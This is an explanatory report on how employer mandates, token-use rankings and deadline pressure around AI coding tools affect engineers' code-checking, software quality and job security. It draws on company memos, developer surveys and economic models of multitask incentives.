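# Workplace pressure to use AI coding tools and its effects on engineers' quality standards and job security

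## AI coding tools, quality checks and the pressures on engineers

AI coding tools write or change software at a developer's request. An AI coding assistant suggests or writes code, while a coding agent carries out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running tests itself. Developers mostly adopted these tools by choice, but since 2025 many employers have required their use, tracked it, and planned on faster delivery because of it. Engineers and managers disagree about how this has affected software and the people who make it. Much of the disagreement is about quality standards, the checks that engineers hold themselves to before code ships. Many of these checks are voluntary in practice, even where company rules require them.

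### From request to release

Suppose an online shop wants to accept discount codes. An engineer reads the existing code to find where the shop calculates prices, then writes the new part. Much of the work is handling cases the request didn't mention, such as a customer entering two codes at once or returning one item from a discounted order. An engineer in a hurry can leave those cases out, and can also skip reading the code around the change. The discount will still work in a demonstration, because a demonstration uses one code and one order.

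The next check is the tests, small programs that run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the correct answers. Teams usually run all of them automatically whenever someone proposes a change, and a failing test blocks the change, but an error that no test covers can still get through. The engineer can test only the ordinary case, or let a coding agent write the tests along with the code. If the agent has misunderstood how refunds work, it may make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, which will then pass.

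The engineer then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes for others to check before it joins the shared code. It shows every added and deleted line, along with a written explanation. Reviewers prefer pull requests that are short and explain why the author made the change that way, and both take the author time. Agents write fluent descriptions, so a pull request of two thousand lines can look well documented even when its author could not explain half of the lines.

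In code review, another engineer reads the pull request and either approves it or asks for changes. Review catches some faults and means that a second person knows how the code works. But reviewers also have their own work to do, and an approval looks the same in the records whether the reviewer spent an hour on the code or only glanced at it.

Release means putting the approved change on the servers that customers use. Careful teams send it to a small share of customers first, watch the error counts and keep a quick way to undo it. A team that drops these precautions will avoid trouble on most days. Developers have also been slowest to hand this stage over to AI. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in familiar areas and 61% use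 it to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

If the release goes wrong, engineers restore service, often by reversing the change, and then look for the cause. They can move on once service is back without finding it, but the fault may then return later in another form.

Many teams track their change failure rate, the share of software releases that cause a fault needing repair or reversal. A team that makes 100 releases in a month and has to repair five of them has a rate of 5%. If the team speeds up to 200 releases a month and has to repair ten, the rate is still 5%, but customers experience twice as many faults. The rate also depends on what each team counts as a failure.

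Some of the problems caused by hurried work don't appear in that rate. One is technical debt, the future work created by code that was quick to write but is hard to change or maintain. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with borrowing in 1992. An engineer who pastes the discount rule into three places when one would have been enough saves perhaps an hour, but whoever changes the tax rules next year has to find all three copies. Nothing breaks in the meantime, and the extra work often falls to someone else.

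### From completing lines to writing whole changes

GitHub opened Copilot to its first users in 2021. It offered to finish the line or function that a developer was typing. The developer glanced at each suggestion and either took it or kept typing, and so read the code about as fast as it appeared. Later tools handled larger pieces of code. *Survey Questions*, from Google's DORA research programme on software delivery, distinguishes four modes of working with AI: predictive text, chat, a "collaborative" mode for broad changes across the code, and an agent mode in which the AI works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight.

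An engineer using an agent describes the task in ordinary words. The agent searches the code, edits as many files as it needs to, runs the tests, tries again based on any error messages, and may also open the pull request. The engineer may not look at the code until the end.

Coding agents shift engineers' work from writing code to checking it. Someone who writes a change by hand has to work out what each line does. When an agent writes the change, understanding it becomes a separate task, which the engineer can skip. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to make a change that used to take a day, and reading the result properly takes an hour. An engineer who starts six such changes in a day has six hours of reading to do, and so does whoever reviews them.

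*On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, describes a senior engineer in Silicon Valley who took up AI coding and later cut back. In January 2026 he was delighted with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and guessed it cut a week's task to two days. Months later, features he had generated with it had crashed his employer's product twice. The code looked reasonable but contained bugs that were hard to spot. He knew he ought to review it, but understanding code one did not write is hard, and he said it was "easy to just blow it off", especially while everyone was trying to go ten times faster. He now writes most of his code by hand and uses AI for narrow chores such as tests and throwaway scripts.

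Some of the programmers who replied to Newport disagreed with this one man's account. One had built several products with Claude Code since the start of the year, used a second AI tool to review the first one's work, and reported that everything was running fine. Those were new projects with no old code to work around, which may explain part of the difference. Another respondent, who works on a large and messy reinsurance system, had to redo most of the tasks he had given to the agent.

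Surveys also find a growing burden of checking AI output. Sonar (2026), which sells code-checking software and so has an interest in the result, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and described a "verification bottleneck". Respondents still spent about 24% of their week on tedious or frustrating work, part of which is now correcting and rewriting unreliable AI output. Atlassian, a software company that sells to the same customers, found that the share of developers who save ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders in that survey reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. People often estimate their own time poorly, but these estimates have become less favorable to the tools as use has spread.

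Most professional developers now use AI coding tools. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains makes programming software, including AI tools, but it set quotas by region and weighted the answers to correct for, among other things, respondents' familiarity with its own products. In January, JetBrains (2026) had found only 74% of developers using a specialised AI coding tool of any kind. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers using AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Stack Overflow recruits the volunteers for that series mainly through its own site, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes, and the question changed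 in 2026.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) puts daily use of agents much lower, at 37% in late April 2026, up from 14% a year earlier. Its 1,100 respondents included executives, students and academic researchers as well as programmers, and the question covered agents for any kind of work. Neither point can explain the whole gap, because even among full-stack developers, who build both the visible and the hidden parts of an application, only 40% used agents daily. The surveys were also some weeks apart in a year of rapid change. The JetBrains figure of 68% is the better estimate because it comes from a larger, weighted sample with a narrower definition of a developer, but it is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

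### Vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, introduced the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described speaking his requests aloud, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back into the tool until they went away. The point was to "forget that the code even exists". He wrote that the code grew beyond what he could easily follow, but that this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

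Vibe coding is accepting AI-written code because it seems to work, without reading or understanding it. The definition depends on what the engineer does after the code is written. An engineer who lets an agent write every line of the discount feature, then reads it, tries it with two codes and a refund, and explains it to a colleague is doing ordinary AI-assisted work. If an engineer writes half the feature by hand and accepts the AI's code for the rest without reading it, the second half is vibe coded. Many people now use the term for any programming with AI, which is one reason surveys disagree about how common vibe coding is.

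Most users of agents say they keep some control over them. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. But approving an agent's steps is a weaker check than reading its code, and even reading may not be enough. In a reply to Newport, a former engineering manager who had gone back to programming described fixing a difficult bug with an AI model, then spending several days reviewing the code before submitting it. The code easily passed a strict review, but a week later the engineer could barely explain the fix to a manager. The engineer lacked the understanding that review is supposed to produce, even though this was not vibe coding, since the engineer had read all the code and a colleague had approved it.

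### Three pressures

Employers can pressure engineers in several ways, and AI has added new forms of each. A usage mandate requires staff to use AI tools and is backed by targets, reviews or penalties. For example, a company might include each engineer's AI use in the annual appraisal or display it on a leaderboard. Delivery pressure is the expectation that engineers produce more, or finish sooner, because they have AI tools. A manager who used to allow two weeks for a discount-code feature might now allow three days. The threat of job loss can be explicit, as when a chief executive tells staff that the company will need fewer engineers next year. This threat causes job insecurity, which is a worker's belief that their job may be lost or lose its value, whether or not it does.

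Usage mandates, tight deadlines and threats of dismissal often arrive together, sometimes in the same memo, but they put different demands on engineers. An engineer can satisfy a usage mandate without producing more work, by running the tool on pointless tasks. Engineers call this tokenmaxxing, after tokens, the word fragments that suppliers count to measure and bill AI use. A tight deadline puts pressure on engineers even without a rule about AI, whether they have never opened the tool or gladly use it all day. The effect of a threat depends on what the employer threatens to dismiss people for. The engineer in Newport's story slowed down and went back to writing code himself after his boss told him he would lose his job if there was one more crash. Had the boss threatened to dismiss whoever shipped least, reviewing code carefully would have put the engineer's job at risk.

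Keeping the pressures separate also helps avoid a common misreading of surveys, which is to mistake approval of AI tools for satisfaction with the job. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses. Of those who answered the question on AI, 62% had a favourable view of using it in their work. Of those who answered the question on job satisfaction, 33% were unhappy at work and 22% were happy, and unhappiness had risen since the year before. The published totals do not show how far the two groups overlap or that AI caused the unhappiness. They do show that a workforce can view AI tools favourably while becoming less happy at work. An engineer may enjoy working with an agent but worry about a deadline that a manager set by counting on the agent's help, and a survey that asks only how people feel about AI will record that engineer as satisfied.

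In the same survey, 48% of respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. These figures suggest that most developers need time to check AI output to use it safely, and that a tight deadline would do harm by reducing that time.

The first question is whether pressure reduces that time and so changes the quality of the software, apart from any effect of AI use itself. Comparing teams that have AI agents with teams that do not cannot answer this, because a team that adopts agents often gets new targets in the same quarter. A better comparison is between engineers who have the same tools but face different demands. The second question is whether pressure changes who keeps a job, which is separate from whether companies will employ fewer engineers overall. For example, a firm might cut a fifth of its engineers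 because sales fell, and still use AI usage scores to choose whom to lay off.

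## What employers have required, from usage targets to dismissals

Employers have done everything from inviting staff to try AI tools to dismissing those who failed to set them up. The best-documented cases come from large, mostly American technology companies, where executives have published their memos or staff have leaked internal ones to reporters.

### Encouragement and performance reviews

In the summer of 2024, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce software company Shopify, invited all staff to experiment with AI. By March 2025 he had decided that this was "too much of a suggestion", and he sent staff a memo making effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, including executives. Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews, and AI was to dominate the prototype phase of projects. Teams that wanted to hire would first have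 to show why they could not get the work done with AI. Lütke posted the memo on X himself because it was leaking.

Fortune (2025) reported that Lütke told staff the hiring question could lead to "really fun discussions and projects". A team that is refused new staff faces delivery pressure, because the same people still have all the work to do. Forrester, a firm that advises companies on technology, objects in *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* that a team cannot prove a negative. It also recommends judicious rather than "reflexive" use of AI, since not all employees know when it is the wrong tool.

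In June 2025 Julia Liuson, who oversaw the Microsoft teams that build developer tools, told managers by email that using AI was "no longer optional". Managers were to consider AI use when assessing each person's performance. Microsoft was also thinking about a formal metric for the following financial year, according to a Business Insider report that HR Grapevine (2025) summarised.

Meta went further that November, when its head of people, Janelle Gale, announced that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" from 2026. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) took this to mean that Meta would reward people who scored highly on AI usage. The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025) instead described a test of whether staff used AI to deliver results or to build tools that made their teams more productive. That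 reading fits the word "impact" better, and the test is harder to pass because it requires finished work, whereas an engineer can raise a usage score with idle prompts. The rule did not apply to 2025 reviews, although Meta encouraged staff to record their AI achievements in that year's self-assessments.

In January 2026 Meta introduced a review system called Checkpoint, which sorts employees into four groups. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to simplify reviews and put more emphasis on rewarding outstanding performance. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the highest performers could earn bonuses of 200% or more.

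### Numeric targets

Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company also has a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. The 80% target covers the workforce as a whole, not each engineer, but a manager whose team falls short has a reason to press individuals.

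Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, expected each person to spend at least $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, an AI code editor, according to *The Pulse* by Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter about the software industry. A small display on an engineer's computer compared their spending with these minimums and updated every 15 minutes. Staff could also look up what any colleague had spent. Salesforce had an upper limit too, but engineers could exceed it by pressing a button, and some departments had removed it. Orosz's account relies on one Salesforce engineer and includes no reply from the company.

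Some Chinese employers judge staff partly by their AI use. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a Chinese business news article about AI use in performance reviews, describes an unnamed internet company in Shenzhen that wants AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code. Missing the target affects a programmer's quarterly review. Programmers there post screenshots in a chat group to complain that the counting system recorded their AI-written code as handwritten. Alibaba and Meituan also include AI measures in staff goals or reviews. Luo Fuli, who leads work on large AI models at Xiaomi, has said publicly that team members who hold fewer than 100 AI conversations a day can resign.

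A quota for AI-written code affects quality more directly than a spending target does. The Salesforce engineer can reach the minimum spend by generating a program and throwing it away, whereas the Shenzhen programmer has to let AI write most of the product. Both can meet their targets even if nobody reads the code.

### Rankings and tokenmaxxing

A prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens. Coding agents use far more because they keep reading files and test results. The supplier's bill already records the total, so an employer can easily rank engineers by token use.

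The best-known ranking was Claudeonomics, which a Meta employee built and named after Anthropic's AI model, Claude. It drew on the AI use of more than 85,000 employees and gave titles such as "Token Legend" to the top 250. Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period. The heaviest user accounted for 281 billion of them, which Munis calculated could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Orosz estimated that the whole company's use would have cost $900 million at list prices, but expected that Meta had a discount and might have paid over $100 million.

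Engineers at Meta told Orosz that many colleagues were leaving agents running for little or no result. One blamed some service failures on careless AI-generated code, written by people who seemed to care more about volume than about the product. This is one developer's impression, and a ranking is only one possible reason for such carelessness. Another engineer speculated that Meta really wanted the extra records of people using AI so that it could train its own coding model.

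Some people at Meta seem to have taken up tokenmaxxing for status. At Microsoft, which has had an internal token ranking since January 2026, an engineer who was fairly new and worried about job security told Orosz they did it to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI questions that the internal documentation already answered, which took about ten times as long. They also had it build a prototype of a feature they never meant to work on, asked for a few changes, and then deleted it all. At other times they gave agents tasks that would have been quicker to do by hand, and watched them fail.

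None of that code reached customers, so the direct harm was that Microsoft paid for it and the engineer spent time on it that could have gone to reviewing or testing. The ranking was also a poor guide to who was writing software. Some of Microsoft's most senior engineers, a group that had generally written little code in the past, were in the top five, and vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings were in the top 20.

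At Salesforce, engineers looked up their colleagues' spending on tokens and used enough to put their own slightly above average. If everyone does this, the average rises even if the employer doesn't change the target.

Amazon's ranking, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI development platform. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that employees were running AI on trivial tasks to raise their usage counts. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching it anyway, according to Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*. At least one employee's AI use did come up in a performance review, where management complained that it was too low, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. The employee responded by automating prompts that had nothing to do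 with the job, and told 404 Media, a technology news site, about cheating on the ranking.

Amazon replied that a group of employees had built Kirorank as an informal tool and that nobody had intended it to promote AI use for its own sake. Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026) also reports that Amazon tracks token use to measure its costs. The employees' fears could still be justified, because even an informal ranking can influence a manager writing a review. Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that an informal ranking can quickly become a team goal and then a formal review criterion.

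### Dismissal at Coinbase

Coinbase, the largest US-based cryptocurrency exchange, is the clearest case of an employer dismissing engineers for not adopting AI tools. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that the company had bought licences for Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and that he had posted a message telling all engineers to set up the tools by the end of the week. Anyone who had not done so would have to explain why at a meeting with him on Saturday.

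Some of those at the meeting had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip. "Some of them didn't, and they got fired," Armstrong said, according to *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He did not say how many people he had dismissed, and Coinbase did not immediately respond to the reporter's request for comment. Armstrong's account is better evidence than an anonymous report because he made the decision himself, but he was telling the story to show how seriously he took AI.

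Armstrong required little of his engineers. He told them that they did not yet have to use the tools every day, only to get started with them, so an engineer could have complied without putting any AI-written code into the product. He dismissed people for ignoring that instruction and, judging by his account, not for the quality or speed of their work. But the engineers who stayed had seen colleagues lose their jobs over AI, and they might have been slower to object to later demands. Armstrong wanted AI to write half of the code by the end of that quarter, up from about a third.

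In May 2026 Coinbase laid off 14% of its staff. According to Fortune (2026), Armstrong argued that a flatter structure would be more efficient and said that AI now let engineers ship in days what used to take much longer. The layoffs were separate from the Saturday meeting, and nothing in Armstrong's explanation suggests that he chose people by how much AI they used.

### Why employers insisted

Armstrong acted because voluntary adoption looked slow. According to Storyboard18, colleagues had warned him that getting even half of the engineers to use the tools could take months. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's ranking sounded unhealthy but accepted the reasoning behind such schemes. He told Roytburg that people are rigid in how they work and that most will not try something new without an incentive. Distrust also holds people back. In research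 by Google's DORA programme, about 30% of developers trusted AI output only a little or not at all.

This argument has weakened since 2025. By mid-2026, the great majority of professional developers in the JetBrains survey were already using coding agents every week, so a mandate could add few new users. Employers can reply that mandates helped cause this adoption, but the survey cannot show whether they did.

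Lütke's argument in his memo is based more on the effort of learning. He wrote that people learn to use AI well only by using it a lot, and that many give up when their first prompt does not produce what they wanted. An engineer who spends a week getting used to an agent works more slowly at first and may miss a deadline, while much of the benefit comes later and goes to the employer. Engineers may therefore practise less than would be good for the company if the choice is left to them. This is a sound reason for an employer to require some practice, and a better one for giving people time to do it. Shopify offered staff a wide choice of tools and channels for sharing prompts, and let them direct their own learning.

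The third reason is competition. Shopify was growing by 20% to 40% a year, and Lütke wrote that everyone had to improve by at least as much just to keep their place. He said he had seen colleagues use AI to get a hundred times as much work done. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Neither executive gave measurements to support these figures, and both were describing their strongest people, who may gain more from the tools than an average engineer. Huxiu attributes much of the pressure in China to managers' fear of missing out. Some employees there could get a proposal approved only by pretending that AI had written it.

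Amazon has defended tracking AI usage. In October 2026 Terk Terkowitz, one of its most senior engineers, made the case in a memo to the company's software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). He argues that Amazon would rather measure long-term results, but that these arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. Usage figures, he says, are available at once and have so far correlated well with the results that matter. Even if the correlation is real, it does not show that AI use caused the results, since effective teams may have adopted AI sooner. It is also partly circular, because Terkowitz counts teams that are not raising their output metrics among those "falling behind", yet he calls measures such as the number of code changes deeply flawed.

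Several of these employers also have a commercial interest in heavy AI use. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all invested heavily in the technology they press on their staff, as Roytburg points out, and a rise in the value of Anthropic made up nearly half of Amazon's profits in one set of results. Nvidia makes the chips that process tokens, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that tokenmaxxing raised revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI before it became clear that it was not necessarily the best strategy for their customers. This does not make the employers' reasons false, but a bank or a hospital should be cautious about copying a policy from a company that profits from AI use.

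### The retreat from token counting

The public Claudeonomics rankings disappeared in April 2026, two days after the technology news site The Information reported on them. A closing message gave the leak of their data as the reason. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken them down by choice, not at the company's request. Meta still had a separate, official dashboard of token use for its software engineers.

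Amazon switched off Kirorank in late May and said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging staff to use AI. But Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees it was shut down because people padding their token counts had pushed up costs, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. He asked them not to use AI just for the sake of it. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* called the timing awkward because Amazon still had its 80% target.

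Microsoft followed in the summer. Jay Parikh, an executive vice-president, told employees by email that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for". The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* reported that the company gave each division a token budget and switched to a cheaper default model. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers 'Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For'* described Microsoft as one of the last major companies to rein in spending.

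Amazon's October memo went furthest in allowing engineers not to use AI. Terkowitz wrote that when current tools do not help with a piece of work, "that is a finding, not a failing". The engineer should record why and discuss it with colleagues and a manager. But he warned that those who do not learn to use AI risk being left behind, and he kept the metrics. Managers are to look at the lowest tenth of AI users to understand why they use it so little, and at the highest tenth to check whether their output has grown to match. He considers it appropriate for engineers to use these metrics, with care, when thinking about their careers. As Tilo observes, the memo does not settle whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions.

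Cost seems to have driven most of this retreat. Orosz reported in April that Uber had used up its 2026 AI token budget in three months. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that more tokens had raised costs without necessarily improving productivity, according to LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026). *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an Axios report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits. Treadwell's explanation to staff was about money, and Microsoft's main changes were budgets and a cheaper model.

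Executives also raised concerns about quality. Terkowitz warned that targets for lines of code encourage needless complexity. In September 2026 Lütke complained of "slop grenades", meaning AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. Parikh told Semafor that generating a lot of code achieves nothing in itself. But none of the reported changes lengthened deadlines or set aside time for review, as a company worried mainly about quality would be expected to do. According to Semafor's analysis, the leading models perform better the more tokens they use on a problem, so an engineer with a new spending limit and the same deadline may get worse code and have no extra time to check and fix it.

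Employers continued to measure token use after the rankings closed. In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI by token use. However, 19% thought tokenmaxxing was effective, and 57% called token use an ineffective measure of real value. In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that some workplaces required employees to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

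In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, Conaway (2026) suggests that employers measure tokens by team, application or type of use, and compare the figures with results such as the cost of each accepted change and the amount of code that engineers have to rewrite. Conaway calls individual scores harmful and company-wide totals meaningless, but grants that ranking developers by token use can push hesitant ones to experiment and can identify heavy users who might teach the others. Shopify renamed its ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cuts off an agent when spending jumps within a day, and its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are building.

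Conaway also links rankings to technical debt, job insecurity, burnout and engineers hiding their best prompts from colleagues. These harms are plausible, but the support for them comes from newsletters, a blog post and a radio programme, not from DORA's own surveys. The source for job insecurity is Orosz's article, which includes the Microsoft engineer's story, so the guidance adds DORA's judgement to that story but should not count as separate evidence.

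### Limits of the company evidence

Memos and news reports show what some employers asked for and what Coinbase did to people who failed to comply, but not how common such policies are. Reporters write about large companies and striking rules, so they are unlikely to cover a small firm with a sensible policy. The LeadDev figure of 58% comes from a wider group, but the published summary doesn't include the number of respondents or how LeadDev found them. An organisation can also count tokens without setting anyone a target.

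The same documents contain little about the mandates' effects. None of these employers has published change failure rates or staff departures from before and after its mandate, and even a clear change would be hard to attribute to the mandate. Meta, for example, introduced its AI expectation in the same year as a new review and bonus system, while the tools were improving every few months.

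## Why pressure could lower quality, and why it might not

Decades before AI coding tools existed, economists and psychologists were studying how targets, deadlines and layoffs affect careful work. Some of their theories predict that pressure lowers quality, and others predict that it does no harm or even helps. The effect depends largely on whether the employer can see the work it doesn't reward.

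### Two tasks, one of them measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may make more items of lower quality or, if inspectors check the items, take less care of the shared machines. Engineers can neglect shared code in the same way, by delivering a feature that works but leaves the code around it harder to change.

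A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an engineer chooses an amount of visible output, v, and an amount of checking, q. The engineer receives a reward of a for each unit of output and b for each unit of checking. The reward for checking need not be money, and may just be pride in the work or the wish not to be woken at night by a fault. The effort costs the engineer:

(v² + q²)/2 + vq/2

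Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of a task is more tiring than the last. The final term, vq/2, means that doing more of one task makes the other more tiring, as when the engineer has to fit both into the same afternoon.

The engineer adds output (v) until the effort of one more unit equals its reward (a), which happens when v + q/2 = a. For checking (q), which the engineer values at b per unit, the condition is q + v/2 = b. If a and b are both 1, output and checking are both 0.67. If a manager then raises a to 1.5 and b stays at 1, output doubles to 1.33 and checking halves to 0.33. The engineer values checking as much as before, but the extra output takes time and energy away from it.

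| Situation | a | b | Output (v) | Checking (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Higher reward for output | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Higher reward for both | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Cheaper checking, original rewards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cheaper checking, higher reward for output | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Checking falls only because the two tasks compete for time. Without the term vq/2, the engineer would set v equal to a and q equal to b, and a higher reward for output would not change checking. If doing one task made the other easier, a higher reward for output would increase both. This could happen when an engineer writes good tests first and a coding agent uses them to correct its own work. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that a reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one when the two compete, and is more worth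 paying when each makes the other easier.

The effect of pressure also depends on how much effort checking takes. Suppose a better tool reduces that effort, so that q²/2 replaces q² in the formula. With a at 1.5, output and checking both come to 1, which is more checking than the engineer did before the manager applied any pressure. But the two tasks still compete. With the better tool and a at 1, the engineer would do 2 units of checking and ship nothing. That result is unrealistic, but it shows that raising a to 1.5 still halves the checking. Once a reaches 2, checking falls to zero with or without the tool, so a better tool can make up for only a limited amount of pressure.

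The manager could reward checking as well. Raising b to 1.25 brings checking back to 0.67 and still leaves output well above where it started. But the manager would have to be able to observe checking, and it is hard to tell whether a reviewer really understood a change.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when an employer can measure one task accurately but can't observe another important one, the best policy can be to pay a fixed wage. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Homeowners can easily check the completion date but not the builder's attention to detail, which a bonus for finishing on time would reduce. In their model, the builder can move effort freely between the two tasks, so any bonus shifts all of it to meeting the deadline. Engineers are unlikely to shift all their effort in this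 way.

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, makes a similar argument without mathematics. An American insurer tried to measure the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid them too little but usually kept quiet when it paid too much, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blames such results partly on managers' fascination with simple numbers and partly on the fact that some parts of a job are much easier to see than others. One of the common mistakes he lists is hoping for total quality but rewarding shipping on schedule, even with defects.

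The British economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy in 1975, which people now usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This applies to Amazon's usage figures. Amazon defends them on the grounds that they have so far correlated well with results, but tokenmaxxing can break that correlation. In the two-task model, however, the measure stays accurate. The engineer really does produce twice as much, so a manager who audits the output figures will find nothing wrong.

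### Costs that fall on other people

An engineer who skips a check often leaves extra work for someone else. Suppose half an hour of extra checking would save a reviewer 20 minutes and a later maintainer two hours. The team would save almost two hours overall, but the engineer would lose half an hour and might miss a deadline.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises the standard theory of this problem, published by Holmström in 1982. Each member of a team puts in all of their own effort but receives only a share of what it produces. An engineer who receives a tenth of the benefit of careful work will stop checking when another hour would save the team less than ten hours, even though the team gains whenever an hour of checking saves it more than one. Holmström showed that when nobody can observe individual effort and the team divides up everything it earns, there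 is generally no way to divide the earnings that leads everyone to put in the amount of effort that is best for the team. The team also needs something else, such as monitoring or penalties.

Coding agents probably make this problem worse, because they speed up writing code more than they speed up understanding it during review. Reviewers also have a reason to hurry, since customers and later maintainers get most of the benefit of a careful review. The problem should be smaller in a stable team whose members maintain their own code, because someone who makes a careless change is more likely to have to fix it.

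*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI output. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. The employer usually gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does, so the worker may rationally check less than the employer wants.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a worker gains 8 from success, loses 6 from failure, and succeeds 75% of the time by hand, which takes effort valued at 2.5. The worker is very bad at spotting AI errors. If the AI succeeds 55% of the time, handing over the task lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. That reduces the worker's expected gain by 2.8, more than the effort saved, so the worker does the task by hand. If a better AI succeeds 65% of the time, handing over the task reduces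 the expected gain by only 1.4, so the worker hands it over. The success rate then falls from 75% to 65% because the AI improved. But once the AI succeeds more often than the worker would alone, even unchecked use raises the success rate. Workers who are good at checking can benefit from a less accurate AI, because they catch many of its mistakes.

Huang and colleagues also add a time limit to the model. A tight limit can rule out both manual work and thorough checking, and push workers towards accepting AI output as it is. Rewarding checks that the employer can observe has the opposite effect. They illustrate the model with data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician matched the experts' diagnosis in 17 of 38 cases when working alone. With AI help, the clinician matched it in 15 and spent about a third less time. A difference of two cases is too small to prove anything, and the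 researchers present the exercise as a way to apply the model, not as a test of it.

### Deadlines that nobody can meet

Pressure may also build on itself. Van Oorschot and colleagues found that as schedule pressure mounted, software teams paid less attention to finding errors and took more shortcuts, according to a summary by BI Norwegian Business School. This led to more errors, which took more time to repair. If AI speeds up coding and a manager immediately shortens the deadline to match, the team has no spare time to break this cycle.

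Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, argued that adding slack to the schedule, the usual remedy, doesn't always protect quality and that aggressive deadlines can sometimes eliminate shortcuts. In his model, two developers report to the same manager, and one who faces an impossible deadline can either admit the delay or take a shortcut that the manager won't notice. Shortcuts can do serious damage later. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes one that was taken to meet a deadline for new factory software and ended up shutting the plant. But admitting a delay hurts a developer's career only if the other developer appears to be on time, so neither looks bad if both admit they are late.

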